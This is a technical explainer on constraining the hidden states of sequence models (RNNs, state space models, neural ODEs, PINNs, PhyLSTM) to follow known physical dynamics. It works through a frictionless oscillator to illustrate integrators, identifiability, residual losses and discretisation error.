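# Enforcing known dynamics on the hidden states of learned sequence models

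## Hidden states, known dynamics and initial conditions

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that processes ordered data, such as the words of a text or the readings of a sensor, one item at a time. Many sequence models carry a vector of numbers, called the hidden state and written h, from each step to the next. This vector is the model's only record of what came before. Ordinary training requires only that these numbers produce good outputs, so researchers who examine a trained model usually have to work out afterwards what the numbers mean.

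An engineer who models a pendulum or an electrical circuit often has equations for how the system changes over time and knows its starting state. She can then require the model's hidden state to follow those equations from that starting state. The equations, fixed before training, are the known dynamics, and the hidden state's value at the first step is the initial condition. She can build this requirement into the loss function (the number that training reduces), the architecture (the form of the computation, set before training), or both.

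### The state update

A model with a hidden state has two parts:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

y(t) = G(h(t))

Here t is the step number, x(t) is the input and y(t) is the output. F is the state update, and G is the readout, which maps the hidden state to outputs or to named physical quantities. Model families differ mainly in what they use for F.

The simplest recurrent neural network uses F(h, x) = tanh(Wh + Ux + b). Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b, and tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1. The formula contains no physics, so if two entries of h end up tracking a position and a speed, it is because doing so improved the outputs during training.

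A state space model starts from an equation in continuous time, h′ = Ah + Bx, where the prime means rate of change. A computer needs steps, so the designer picks a step length Δ and converts the equation. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, give the converted form that the first two models of the Mamba family use. Up to the labelling of the inputs, it is

h(t+1) = e^(ΔA) h(t) + ΔB x(t)

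The matrix exponential e^(ΔA) carries the state forward by exactly Δ when no input arrives. In Mamba models, the current input also sets Δ and B, and a larger Δ makes the earlier state decay faster and gives the new input more weight.

A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) uses a network to compute the hidden state's rate of change. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) noted that many networks already compute h + f(h), a state plus a correction, which resembles one crude step along a curve. They let the step size shrink to zero, which gives h′ = f(h, t, θ) with learned weights θ, and solved the equation with a standard numerical solver. F is then the solver's computation from one observation to the next, so the observations can come at uneven intervals.

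### What an equation and a starting point determine together

A differential equation gives the rate of change at every possible state, but not which state the system is in. Tahimi (2026) works through the example y′ + y = 0 by hand in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. The curve y = c·e^(−t) satisfies this equation for any constant c, including c = 0, which gives a flat line. Adding the initial condition y(0) = 1 leaves only y = e^(−t). The equation and the initial condition together form an initial value problem. If the equation is smooth enough and does not change with time, the state at any one moment determines the whole trajectory, earlier as well as later.

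A frictionless mass on a spring makes a convenient test case throughout, because its motion has a simple formula. In units where the mass and the spring's stiffness both equal 1, the equations are

q′ = p, p′ = −q, starting at (q, p) = (1, 0)

where q is the displacement and p the momentum. Someone pulls the mass out by one unit and lets go. The exact solution is q(t) = cos t, p(t) = −sin t, with t now standing for time. The point (q, p) runs clockwise round a circle of radius 1 and returns to its start after 2π, or about 6.28, units of time. Along the way q² + p² stays at 1. A quantity that the dynamics keep constant like this is an invariant. The pendulum that Legaard, Schranz and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Neural Network-Based Models for Simulating Dynamical Systems*, use as their case study obeys nearly the same equations when its swings are small.

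Now take steps of Δ = 0.1, so that step n falls at time 0.1n and a full turn lasts just under 63 steps. One exact step is a rotation:

q(t+Δ) = q(t) cos Δ + p(t) sin Δ

p(t+Δ) = −q(t) sin Δ + p(t) cos Δ

Since cos 0.1 ≈ 0.995004 and sin 0.1 ≈ 0.099833, the state moves from (1, 0) to (0.995004, −0.099833), and then to (0.980067, −0.198669). This rotation is the matrix e^(ΔA) in the state space model, where A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

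### From an equation to a step

Few equations have a formula like that. A numerical integrator, or solver, instead approximates the solution using only the rate of change. The simplest is forward Euler, in which the next state is the current state plus Δ times the current rate. At (1, 0) the oscillator's rate is (0, −1), so forward Euler gives (1, −0.1), and the position is off by 0.005. Each step also multiplies the distance from the origin by about 1.005, so by the time the mass should be back where it began, that distance has grown from 1 to 1.37.

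Better methods, such as Runge–Kutta, evaluate the rate at several points within a step and combine the results. Some solvers also adjust the step length as they go. *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020) notes that the designer of a neural ODE cannot control how many steps such a solver takes, and that the model often runs slower than an ordinary network as a result.

Designers of state space models must make the same choice of recipe. The last column below is based on Lahoti and colleagues' list of structured state space models, and the other figures are calculated from the oscillator.

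| Rule for one step of 0.1 | Result from (1, 0) | Distance from origin after 63 steps | State space models that use it for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (matrix exponential) | (0.995004, −0.099833) | 1 | S4D, S5, Mamba family |
| Forward Euler (rate at the start of the step) | (1, −0.1) | 1.368 | – |
| Backward Euler (rate at the end) | (0.990099, −0.099010) | 0.731 | – |
| Trapezoidal (average of both rates) | (0.995012, −0.099751) | 1 | S4 |
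| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | (0.995004, −0.099833) | 1.000 | – |

The trapezoidal rule keeps the state on the circle but turns it slightly too slowly, by 0.09992 instead of 0.1 at each step.

All this assumes that the model's A can equal the oscillator's A, which is impossible for some popular models. The eigenvalues of a matrix determine whether the state's components grow, shrink or rotate. The oscillator's are i and −i, so its state only rotates. Mamba and Mamba-2 have real state matrices, as *TIDES* (2026) points out, whereas S5 and Mamba-3 have complex ones. Without input, one step of Mamba-2 multiplies the state by a number between 0 and 1, so a state at (1, 0) moves straight towards the origin without rotating. Lahoti and colleagues gave Mamba-3 its complex state partly to remove this kind of limit. On synthetic arithmetic tasks, Mamba-3 scored close to perfect, while Mamba-2 and a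 version of Mamba-3 without rotation did no better than random guessing.

Complex eigenvalues alone are not enough to reproduce the undamped oscillator, because its eigenvalues have a real part of exactly zero. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (2024) describes SaShiMi, a follow-up to S4 that forces the real part of every eigenvalue below zero to guarantee stability. Under that constraint, a state can oscillate, but its oscillations decay.

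### Constraining outputs and constraining the state

These limits apply to the hidden state of a single layer. A deep stack of such layers could still output a very accurate cosine, because accurate outputs do not require a hidden state that follows the oscillator's dynamics.

Suppose a model has to output only the position q. One design keeps (q, p) as its hidden state and applies the exact rotation. Another uses a clock as its hidden state, a single number that goes up by 0.1 at every step, and its readout takes the cosine. Both output exactly cos(0.1n) at every step n, so they satisfy any constraint on the outputs equally well, but only the rotating state obeys q′ = p and p′ = −q. If the mass is instead released from (0.5, 0), the rotating model needs only a new starting value, while the clock model can't produce the smaller swing because its starting value sets only the phase.

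In some models, the state and the observed quantity are the same. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (2026) allows the state to be, for example, the proportion of households living in concrete structures, so a constraint on the state is also a constraint on the observed quantity. Other models use a latent state, which nobody observes directly, and a readout that maps it to the observed quantity. Chen and colleagues did this for two-dimensional spirals. A recurrent network read each sequence backwards to estimate the initial state, a solver moved the four-dimensional state forward, and another network converted it into points on the plane. Nothing in the set-up assigned a meaning to any of the four dimensions.

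According to *State Space Models as Foundation Models*, S4 trains in a convolutional form, which computes outputs directly from inputs, and uses the step-by-step form only at inference. Constraining its hidden state during training therefore requires computing that state separately.

### Physics-informed neural networks

The practice of training a network against an equation grew up around models that carry no state from step to step. A physics-informed neural network takes a time t as its input and returns the solution at that time. For the oscillator it would return two numbers, q̂(t) and p̂(t). Automatic differentiation, the same machinery that computes gradients for training, supplies their derivatives with respect to t. The amounts by which the equations fail, q̂′ − p̂ and p̂′ + q̂, are the residuals, and training minimises

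mean of [(q̂′ − p̂)² + (p̂′ + q̂)²] over chosen times + λ[(q̂(0) − 1)² + p̂(0)²]

where the designer picks the weight λ. If there are measurements, another term can compare the network with them.

Tahimi works through an example in which a network with 22 parameters learns to solve y′ + y = 0. Before training, at t = 0.5, the network returns 0.1768 with a slope of 0.5513. The equation requires a slope of −0.1768, so the residual is 0.7281. At t = 0 the network returns −0.1210 instead of 1. With the initial-condition term weighted by λ = 10, the loss is 13.1, nearly all of it from that term. After training, the relative error against e^(−t) is about 0.04%, although training used no values of the true solution beyond the initial condition. Training could not have worked without the initial-condition term, because the flat line y = 0 also has zero residual.

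Both terms in this loss are soft constraints: penalties that discourage violations without excluding them. *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (2024) uses the word for boundary and initial conditions in just this sense, because the final model may meet them only approximately. A hard constraint is a design under which violations cannot occur, apart from numerical error. Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis, in *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, had already built one in 1997. For an equation with starting value A they wrote the solution as A + xN(x), where N is the network and x the variable that starts at zero. Applied to the oscillator, their form is

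q̂(t) = 1 + t·N₁(t), p̂(t) = t·N₂(t)

At t = 0 the network terms vanish, so the initial state is (1, 0) whatever the weights. The differential equation was only a soft constraint, and training on the first test problem applied it at just ten evenly spaced points. A single model can therefore combine a hard constraint on its initial state with a soft one on its dynamics.

Legaard and colleagues call networks of this type direct-solution models. Their main limitation is that the weights encode the initial condition, so the network has to be retrained to release the mass from (0.5, 0). A time-stepper, by contrast, computes the next state from the current one, as a solver does, and can start from any state. Its drawback appears in a rollout, a prediction that feeds the model's own states or outputs back into it for many steps, because each error becomes part of the next input. The simplest time-stepper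 that Legaard and colleagues tried on the pendulum was a plain network that maps one state to the next, trained on 100 pairs of successive states. It followed the true motion for a few steps and then quickly diverged. Extrapolation, meaning prediction beyond the times, starting points or parameters seen in training, is even harder.

The hidden state of a sequence model exists only at discrete time steps, so it has no derivative in t from which to compute a residual. The residual is instead the gap between h(t+1) and the state that an integrator reaches from h(t), and it includes the integrator's error. For example, the oscillator's exact trajectory has a residual of about 0.005 at every step when checked against forward Euler with Δ = 0.1. A soft constraint based on this residual therefore penalises the correct motion. If the designer makes the Euler step the state update, the constraint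 is hard and the model satisfies it exactly, but its trajectory spirals outward.

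## Deciding what the hidden state stands for

To compute the residual of the oscillator's equations, a designer has to know which numbers in h are the displacement and the momentum. The equations contain just these two quantities, while h may have hundreds of entries, called hidden units. The designer therefore needs a map from the hidden units to the displacement and momentum, and applies the constraint to its output.

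### Three kinds of map

The simplest map reserves the first entry of h for q and the second for p, and leaves the rest free. The physical state can then be read directly from those two entries. But nothing forces the readout to use them, so they can trace a perfect circle while the model's predictions depend only on the free entries.

A linear projection multiplies the hidden state h by a two-row matrix P and treats the result, Ph, as (q, p), so the network can spread each quantity over many units. Reserved units are the special case in which P picks out two entries of h. If the designer fixes P in advance and its rows are independent, a change of coordinates turns the projection into two reserved units, so the two methods are nearly equivalent in principle. If training also adjusts P, the residual can fall because P changed, even if the motion has not improved.

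Pixels relate nonlinearly to an angle, so models that work from images usually learn an encoder, a network that turns observations into a state, and a decoder, which turns the state back into observations. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Physics Constrained Dynamics Using Autoencoders*, built a model of this kind called ALPS. Its encoder estimates a state for every moment in a window of 100 observations, and another network estimates unknown physical parameters, such as friction, from those states. An ODE solver then simulates the whole window from the first encoded state, and the decoder reconstructs the observations from the simulated states. Training penalises differences between real and reconstructed observations and between encoded and simulated states. A further term keeps the encoded states close to a simple probability distribution. The decoder receives only simulated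 states, so it can't bypass the physics, whereas a readout can bypass reserved units.

*Towards Physically Interpretable World Models* (Mao and Ruchkin, 2024) presents a world model, the part of an agent that predicts how its environment will respond. The model first compresses an image into discrete codes and then extracts the physical state from the codes. Mao and Ruchkin argue against reducing an image directly to a few physical numbers, because those numbers cannot hold the whole image and reconstruction suffers. In models with separate physical and visual units, information tends to leak between the two. They also tried to give the codes themselves a physical meaning, but training then used only a small subset of the codes.

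### The same model in other coordinates

Take a trained model with state update F and readout G, and any invertible matrix T. Define a second model whose state is h̃ = Th:

F̃(h̃, x) = T F(T⁻¹h̃, x)

G̃(h̃) = G(T⁻¹h̃)

If the second model starts at Th(0), its state equals Th(t) at every later step, because T⁻¹ undoes T before F acts. The new readout also undoes T, so the two models give identical outputs for every input and cannot be distinguished using output data.

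The form of F limits which T can arise in practice. In a linear state space model with an unrestricted A, T can be any invertible matrix, with TAT⁻¹ replacing A. In the simple tanh recurrent network, generally only reordering the units or flipping their signs preserves the form of the update.

Known dynamics exclude many of these alternatives. For example, doubling the second unit of the oscillator to get p̃ = 2p turns q′ = p and p′ = −q into q′ = p̃/2 and p̃′ = −2q. The outputs stay the same, but the new state no longer satisfies the known equations.

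### What the oscillator's equations leave open

Some choices of T survive the constraint. These are the matrices that commute with the dynamics, meaning that applying T and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then applying T. Write J for the oscillator's matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and I for the identity matrix. The matrices that commute with J are exactly

aI + bJ, with rows (a, b) and (−b, a)

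for any numbers a and b. Such a matrix turns the true state into

u = aq + bp, v = −bq + ap

Differentiating gives u′ = ap − bq = v and v′ = −bp − aq = −u, so u and v also satisfy the oscillator's equations. The pair (u, v) is the true state after a rotation and a rescaling by √(a² + b²). With a = 0 and b = 2, for instance, the hidden state at the moment of release is (0, −2) although the mass is at (1, 0). The unit labelled "displacement" then holds twice the momentum, yet the residual is zero at every step.

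The rotation is equivalent to a shift in time, so a quarter turn produces the state that the system reaches a quarter of a period later. Other systems whose equations do not change with time have the same ambiguity, because shifting a trajectory by a fixed interval gives another solution. A pendulum's equation excludes rescaling, since sin 2φ is not 2 sin φ, but it allows the time shift and the mirror image.

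Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, proved a general result that covers this case. If the way hidden properties evolve is known exactly, they can be recovered up to the equivariances that the mechanisms share, which are the transformations that commute with the evolution. Additional mechanisms can therefore reduce the ambiguity. Suppose that a known force x pushes the mass, so that p′ = −q + x. A push moves the true state in the direction (0, 1) and the transformed state in the direction (b, a). The known equation allows only (0, 1), so b = 0 and a = 1, and the state is fully determined.

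### States that satisfy the constraint and carry little information

Setting a = b = 0 sends every state to the origin. A mass at rest in its equilibrium position always obeys q′ = p and p′ = −q, so a projection with P = 0 has zero residual. Under a soft constraint, training can also lower the residual just by shrinking P. Shrinking P tenfold cuts the squared residual a hundredfold without improving the dynamics.

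Models that learn their dynamics have the same weakness. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder together with a neural ODE so that simulating an encoded state forward gives the encoding of the later observation. An encoder with a constant output meets this condition trivially. To prevent this collapse, one version is trained to pick the right future state from among wrong ones, and another pushes the distribution of states towards a Gaussian. The two versions predicted their own encoded states one second ahead with scores of 96% and 98%, against 37% and 51% for baselines trained on single steps. The better version controlled a pendulum and a two-jointed arm from pixels, but neither version solved CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. Its best reward there was 232 out of 1,000, while DreamerV3, a world model trained with rewards, reached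 899.

Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, measured how little a predictable state can contain. His framework lists six properties that a designer may want from a latent state:

- It retains what predictions of the future need.
- It is compact.
- It evolves predictably.
- It is compatible with the observations.
- It ignores nuisances such as sensor offsets.
- It has a chosen internal structure.

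He treats each property as separate from the loss that encourages it and the test that checks it. In his benchmark, a point mass moves inside a box, and the model compresses 12 noisy measurements into four numbers. When he trained only for predictable evolution, the error in predicting the next latent state was 0.0000078, over 100 times smaller than in any other configuration he reports. But a linear fit from the latent state to the true positions and velocities explained only 9% of their variance. A configuration that still emphasized predictability but added small penalties, including one that keeps every latent dimension varying and discourages duplication, raised this to 79% without reconstructing the measurements. His transition function was learned, which gives training more room for trivial solutions than fixed equations do.

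A state can also vary widely and still omit something important. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) call this "physical representation laziness" in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*. They studied LeWorldModel, which predicts its own next latent state and uses a penalty against collapse. In their test, a white ball bounces by itself and a red ball moves only when the agent acts on it. Distances between latent states correlated at 0.40 with differences in the white ball's position and at about zero with differences in the red ball's. The agent had to steer the red ball, and its four-step plans succeeded 1.1% of the time.

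Zhu and colleagues then added a small network that learns to recover the balls' bounding boxes from the latent state during training. Its targets are sines and cosines of each box's position and size, summed over identical balls so that their order does not matter. The success rate rose to 92.4%, and on four other tasks it rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. The boxes came from the simulators, so these figures depend on accurate labels. The extra network had to stay shallow, because laziness began to return when it was slightly deeper.

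The correlation only measures whether physical differences affect latent distances, so it is an imperfect measure of what a latent state contains. On two of the four other tasks, it stayed near zero even with the extra network, yet plans still succeeded 90% and 70% of the time.

### Tying the state to the world

Resolving the remaining ambiguity requires information that connects the hidden state to the real system. The table shows how several kinds of such information apply to the oscillator when the mass is released from (1, 0) and the hidden state already satisfies the equations.

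| Added information | What it requires of a and b | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A learned decoder must reconstruct the observations | Not both zero | Every other rotation and scale |
| One label: displacement is 1 at release | a = 1 | Any value of b |
| Interval labels: both quantities within 0.1 of the truth throughout | (a − 1)² + b² ≤ 0.01 | A small disc of values |
| The initial condition (1, 0) | a = 1, b = 0 | Nothing |
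| A known readout: the first unit is the displacement | a = 1, b = 0 | Nothing |

Reconstruction with a learned decoder does not fix the hidden state's coordinates, because the decoder can undo any invertible change to them. A known readout constrains them more because it stays fixed during training. The initial condition acts as a single complete label if the designer knows which recordings start there. The table also assumes a linear map. A nonlinear encoder could use a different scale and angle for each size of swing, and a single release from (1, 0) would then determine them only on the circle of radius 1.

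A model can reconstruct images well without recovering the correct state. Yang and colleagues compared ALPS on the pendulum with a plain autoencoder (an encoder and decoder without the physics) that had a latent state of the same size. The plain autoencoder had a lower image reconstruction error, 601 against 1,697, but a much higher error in the physical state, 3,041 against 86. Part of the gap in state error arises because the plain autoencoder had no reason to use the true units, and the same information in other coordinates would also score badly. Yang and colleagues report that without the penalty on encoded states, the encoder can produce arbitrary sequences. Without the penalty on observations, the reconstructed images got worse, which harmed the training of the whole model.

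The decoder's targets also affect what the state retains. Some of Quellec's 12 measurements contain sensor offsets unrelated to the motion. A model trained to predict all 12 retained enough of this information for a classifier to identify the sensor condition from the latent state 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When he trained a similar model to predict only six measurements without offsets, the classifier's accuracy fell to 26%, and the latent state still supported accurate predictions of the motion. He had to know how the sensors worked to choose those six.

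*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) recommends using every form of supervision available in a dataset. Exact labels for particular dimensions are the strongest form, and weaker ones include intervals and constraints on whole trajectories. Mao and Ruchkin used intervals up to a tenth as wide as the state's full range, with randomly shifted centres. At each training step they drew a value from the interval and penalised the squared distance to it. The prediction that minimises this penalty on average is the interval's midpoint, so the intervals act as noisy labels rather than as limits within which every value is equally acceptable.

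Their model's error after 30 steps of the cart-pole task was 1.27 with unshifted intervals. Two other autoencoders that used the same equations had errors of about 2.6, and versions that replaced the equations with a recurrent network had errors of nearly 8. The largest shifts raised their model's error to 2.15.

### Observability

All of this assumes the observations contain enough information to determine the state. A system is observable if its outputs over some time interval, together with any known inputs, determine the state at the start of that interval. This definition assumes the dynamics and the readout are known.

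One reading of the oscillator's displacement says nothing about its momentum, but two readings are enough. Solving the exact step for the momentum gives

p(t) = [q(t+Δ) − q(t) cos Δ] / sin Δ

Two position readings taken Δ apart determine the momentum unless Δ is a multiple of half a period, when sin Δ is zero. Short steps magnify noise. With Δ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the later reading becomes an error of about 0.1 in the momentum. A sensor that measured only q² + p² would never show where the state was on its circle in the (q, p) plane, however long it ran.

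The same limits apply to image-based models, since a still frame shows position but not velocity. Schmidt and colleagues give their encoder three frames at a time, on the principle that different states must produce different histories. Mao and Ruchkin's encoder estimates only what a single image shows, and the equations give the velocity from two successive estimates. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler version of ALPS that estimates positions and calculates velocities from the differences between successive ones. On two orbiting bodies filmed at only 6 frames a second, its state error was 511, compared with 0.45 for the full model, which uses the whole window.

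They also describe a system with two components in which a sensor reads only the first. The coefficient b couples the components, and c sets how fast the second one decays. If b is zero, the second component never affects the first, so neither the second component nor c affects the readings. A model could still reserve a unit for the second component and make that unit follow the component's equation exactly from any starting value. The residual would be zero, and no observation could show that the unit's value was wrong.

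### How much of the dynamics the designer knows

The oscillator's ambiguity was small because the designer knew its equations completely. She may instead know their form but not all their parameters. For example, the equations may be q′ = p/m and p′ = −kq, with unknown mass m and stiffness k. Doubling p, m and k together leaves the motion of q unchanged, so she can determine only the ratio k/m from recordings of q.

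Mao and Ruchkin's cart-pole results contain a gap of this kind. The true pole mass, cart mass and force are 0.1, 1 and 10, and their model learned 0.127, 1.270 and 12.71. All three are about 1.27 times too large, while the pole's length came out correctly at 0.500. The motion depends on the ratios between the masses and the force, so accurate state labels cannot determine the common factor, though knowing one of the masses would. The factor rose to 1.41 and then about 1.50 as the labels got noisier, before falling back to around 1.3 at the noisiest setting. The baselines' estimates were about four to six times too large, length included. Mao and Ruchkin write that their model avoids this scaling ambiguity, but it does so only for the length and merely reduces the error in the masses and the force.

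In other cases a whole term is missing, such as an unknown friction force, and a network N has to learn it: p′ = −q + N(q, p). If q′ = p is still exact and the readout outputs q, the second unit must equal the rate of change of the first, whatever N learns. The state keeps its meaning even when a large part of the equations is unknown, as long as the equation that defines the state is known.

Knowing only an invariant constrains the hidden state much less than knowing the full dynamics. If the designer knows that q² + p² stays constant, she can penalise changes in it or move the state back onto its circle after every step. The state could still move around the circle at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction, or not move at all.

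Ahuja and colleagues extend their result to the least informative case, in which the designer knows only the class the equations belong to. If the designer knows only that the dynamics are linear, every invertible T remains possible, because TAT⁻¹ is also a matrix.

Schmidt and colleagues tested world2vec with polynomial equations on 71 chaotic systems. A random network scrambled each system's true state into 50 numbers, from which the model had to learn both a state and its equations. An affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, turns one polynomial equation into another of the same degree, so the polynomial form cannot single out the true coordinates. After the best affine fit, the learned states explained a median of about 70% of the variance in the true states when the systems ran without noise, and 97% when strong random disturbances spread the states in every direction.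 Schmidt and colleagues used the true states to convert the learned equations into the original coordinates before writing them out. A scientist studying an unknown system would not have the true states, and would get the equations in whatever coordinates training had produced.

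## Writing the dynamics into the loss

Once a designer has chosen a map P from the hidden state to the physical quantities, she can compute the physical state z(n) = P h(n) at every step n and penalise departures from the known dynamics. Write the dynamics as z′ = f(z), so that f(q, p) = (p, −q) for the oscillator. The total loss has three terms:

L = w_data L_data + w_dyn L_dyn + w_init L_init

L_data is the mean squared difference between the model's outputs and the measurements. L_dyn is the mean of |r(n)|², where r(n) is the residual at step n. L_init is |z(0) − z₀|², where z₀ is the known initial condition. A designer can also fix the initial state directly or estimate it from measurements. Only the ratios between the terms' weights affect which model has the lowest loss.

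### Three forms of the residual

The forward-difference residual compares the slope between two successive states with the slope that the equations require:

r(n) = [z(n+1) − z(n)]/Δ − f(z(n))

It costs one evaluation of f per step. The one-step residual compares the next state with the result of a numerical integrator, where Φ stands for one integrator step:

r(n) = z(n+1) − Φ(z(n))

Fourth-order Runge–Kutta needs four evaluations of f for this. Each residual involves only two neighbouring states, so once the model has produced its states, a computer can process all the steps of a sequence at once. The rollout residual runs the integrator for k steps from a single state:

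r(n) = z(n+k) − Φᵏ(z(n))

From each starting state, this takes k times as many evaluations, one after another, and training must keep the intermediate results in memory. ALPS, the autoencoder with a built-in ODE solver, used a residual of this kind. The extra steps make errors that build up slowly easier to detect. If the oscillator's state rotates 1% too slowly, the one-step residual is 0.001. Over 100 steps the gap grows to 0.1, which adds 10,000 times as much to a squared loss.

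When Φ is forward Euler, the one-step residual is the forward-difference residual multiplied by Δ. Both are zero on the same trajectories, but their squares differ by a factor of Δ². With Δ = 0.1, switching from one to the other without adjusting w_dyn changes the strength of the penalty by a factor of 100.

Sequence models need these approximations because their states exist only at discrete steps. *Data-driven modeling of shock physics by physics-informed MeshGraphNets* (2026) uses finite differences for another, practical reason: automatic differentiation has to store every intermediate value, which uses a lot of memory in large models.

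### How the gradient reaches the hidden state

Each physical state z(n) appears in two one-step residuals, as the end of one step and the start of the next. Up to a constant factor, the direct gradient of L_dyn with respect to h(n) is

Pᵀ[r(n−1) − Dᵀ r(n)]

where D is the matrix of derivatives of Φ at z(n), and the superscript T marks a transpose. The r(n−1) part moves the state towards the integrator's prediction from the previous step. The r(n) part changes the state so that the integrator's next prediction lands closer to the model's next state. A designer who wants only the first effect can apply a stop-gradient to Φ(z(n)), which passes the value forward but blocks training signals from changing the state that produced it.

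The hidden state at step n also influences every later state through the state update F. Training accounts for this by working backwards from the end of the sequence. If g(n) is the total gradient with respect to h(n), then

g(n) = direct gradient at n + (∂F/∂h)ᵀ g(n+1)

A residual at step 80 can change how the model computes its state at step 10, but its gradient is first multiplied by the derivatives of F 70 times, which can shrink it towards zero or make it very large. The rollout residual adds a second long product, of the integrator's derivatives. Directions of h that don't affect P's output receive no direct gradient, so the penalty influences them only if they affect P's output at a later step.

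### The oscillator with a forward Euler residual

With Δ = 0.1, the oscillator's exact trajectory has a one-step forward Euler residual of about 0.005 at every step, so the correct motion has an L_dyn of about 0.000025.

A model can lower this to zero and satisfy the initial condition exactly by following the Euler solution. Each Euler step multiplies the distance from the origin by √1.01, so after 100 steps the amplitude is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. The model then predicts a displacement of −1.41, while the true value is −0.84.

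Measurements counteract this, but how much depends on w_dyn. Suppose the data term covers both q and p at all 101 points, without noise, and there is no initial-condition term. If w_dyn is extremely large, the model has to follow an Euler solution. The one that fits the data best starts with an amplitude of 0.76 and ends at 1.24, with an L_data of about 0.021. With w_data = 1, that trajectory has a lower total loss than the exact one only when w_dyn exceeds roughly 800, or roughly 8 for the forward-difference residual.

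The damage starts well before that threshold. With a forward-difference weight of 1, the best compromise starts about 5% too small and ends about 5% too large. A designer who saw these errors might wrongly blame the network or the data.

### Using a better integrator

The table repeats the calculation for other rules. The middle column gives the residual of the exact solution, and the last two describe a model that starts at (1, 0) and drives its own residual to zero.

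| Rule in the one-step residual | Residual of the exact solution | Amplitude after 100 steps | Phase error after 100 steps (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 0.0050 | 1.645 | 0.033 behind |
| Explicit midpoint (second-order Runge–Kutta) | 0.00017 | 1.001 | 0.017 ahead |
| Implicit midpoint | 0.000083 | 1 | 0.008 behind |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 0.000000083 | 0.9999993 | 0.000008 behind |

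With fourth-order Runge–Kutta, the correct motion and the zero-residual motion are practically the same, at the price of four evaluations of f instead of one. The implicit midpoint rule is also attractive here. It evaluates f halfway between the old and new states:

r(n) = z(n+1) − z(n) − Δ f([z(n) + z(n+1)]/2)

Computing the penalty requires evaluating the rule only once for each pair of states, because the model has already supplied both. A simulation has to solve an equation at each step to find the new state.

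In *Automatic-differentiated Physics-Informed Echo State Network (API-ESN)*, Racca and Magri (2021) measured the error caused by a crude derivative in an echo state network, a recurrent network in which the recurrent weights are random and fixed and training adjusts only the readout. The inputs were samples of a smooth signal, so if the signal's rate of change is known, the chain rule gives an exact rate of change for the hidden state. On the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions, this exact method's mean squared error in the derivative was four to seven orders of magnitude smaller than forward Euler's. With forward Euler, larger networks were no more accurate, because the discretisation error was already dominant.

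When Racca and Magri reconstructed an unmeasured variable from the other two, using the exact derivative cut the error by up to a factor of ten for the second variable but made little difference for the third. The third appears in only two of the three equations, so the physics constrains it less. Their method needs the exact rate of change of the inputs, which they computed from the full true state. A laboratory with only partial measurements would have to estimate it.

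### Discretisation error in learned equations

If training learns part of the equations, the learned part can compensate for the integrator's error. Suppose the data follow the exact oscillator, and training fits a linear equation by integrating it with forward Euler. The fit is perfect when one Euler step of the learned equation equals one exact rotation. That requires eigenvalues of about −0.05 ± 0.998i instead of ±i, so the learned equation describes an oscillator with friction. This false friction cancels the growth that Euler adds. An accurate solution of the learned equation loses 39% of its amplitude in 10 units of time.

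In *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, Lu and Tsai (2025) proved results of this type for several integrators. For undamped oscillations, forward Euler and second-order Runge–Kutta always produce false damping, backward Euler always produces false growth, and the implicit midpoint rule produces neither. They also trained a network on a damped pendulum using fourth-order Runge–Kutta. The network fitted the samples well, but an accurate solution of the learned equation grew instead of decaying.

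*Learning continuous models for continuous physics* (2022) shows that the error in a learned coefficient shrinks in proportion to the step size Δ with forward Euler and to Δ² with second-order Runge–Kutta. But a small error can have the wrong sign, and Lu and Tsai show that smaller steps or higher-order explicit methods do not in general prevent false growth. They recommend the implicit midpoint rule when the designer knows only that the equations do not change with time.

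### PhyLSTM: separate losses for separate laws

*Physics-Informed Multi-LSTM Networks for Metamodeling of Nonlinear Structures* (Zhang, Liu and Sun, 2020) presents an early recurrent model with a physics loss, intended as a fast substitute for simulations of buildings in earthquakes. The model uses LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks that carry two vectors, a cell state c and an output vector h computed from it. Learned gates control how much of the cell state to keep at each step. Together, c and h are the hidden state in the sense used so far.

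When steel yields, the force that pushes a building back depends on its past movements as well as its current position. The engineers represent this history by a quantity r that no sensor measures. (This r is not a residual.) In PhyLSTM, one LSTM maps the ground's acceleration a to displacement u, velocity v and r. A second maps those three to the restoring force per unit mass, g. A third, in the larger version called PhyLSTM³, predicts the rate of change of r. Each physical relation has its own loss:

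| Loss | What it penalises | Needs measured responses? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Errors in u and v | Yes |
| Equality | u′ − v | No |
| Governing | v′ + g + Γa, where Γ distributes the ground motion over the floors | No |
| Hysteretic (PhyLSTM³ only) | r′ minus the third network's prediction | No |

The rates of change are estimated with finite differences. PaddleScience's *PhyLSTM*, a later reimplementation, follows the usual method. It calculates the slope at each step by subtracting the previous step's value from the next step's and dividing by 2Δ, with one-sided formulas at the ends. Zhang and colleagues suggested setting all the loss weights to 1 or making each inversely proportional to the size of its term.

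Three of the losses need no measured responses, so training could also use 200 earthquake records with no matching building response. Zhang and colleagues used 46 simulated responses of a three-storey steel frame to seven earthquakes for training and validation, and 760 responses to 90 other earthquakes for testing. The correlation between predicted and true displacement in the worst test case was 0.25 for an ordinary LSTM, 0.74 for PhyLSTM² (the version with two networks) and 0.76 for PhyLSTM³. In a second test, where the rate of change of r mattered more, the worst-case correlation was 0.19 for PhyLSTM² and 0.77 for PhyLSTM³.

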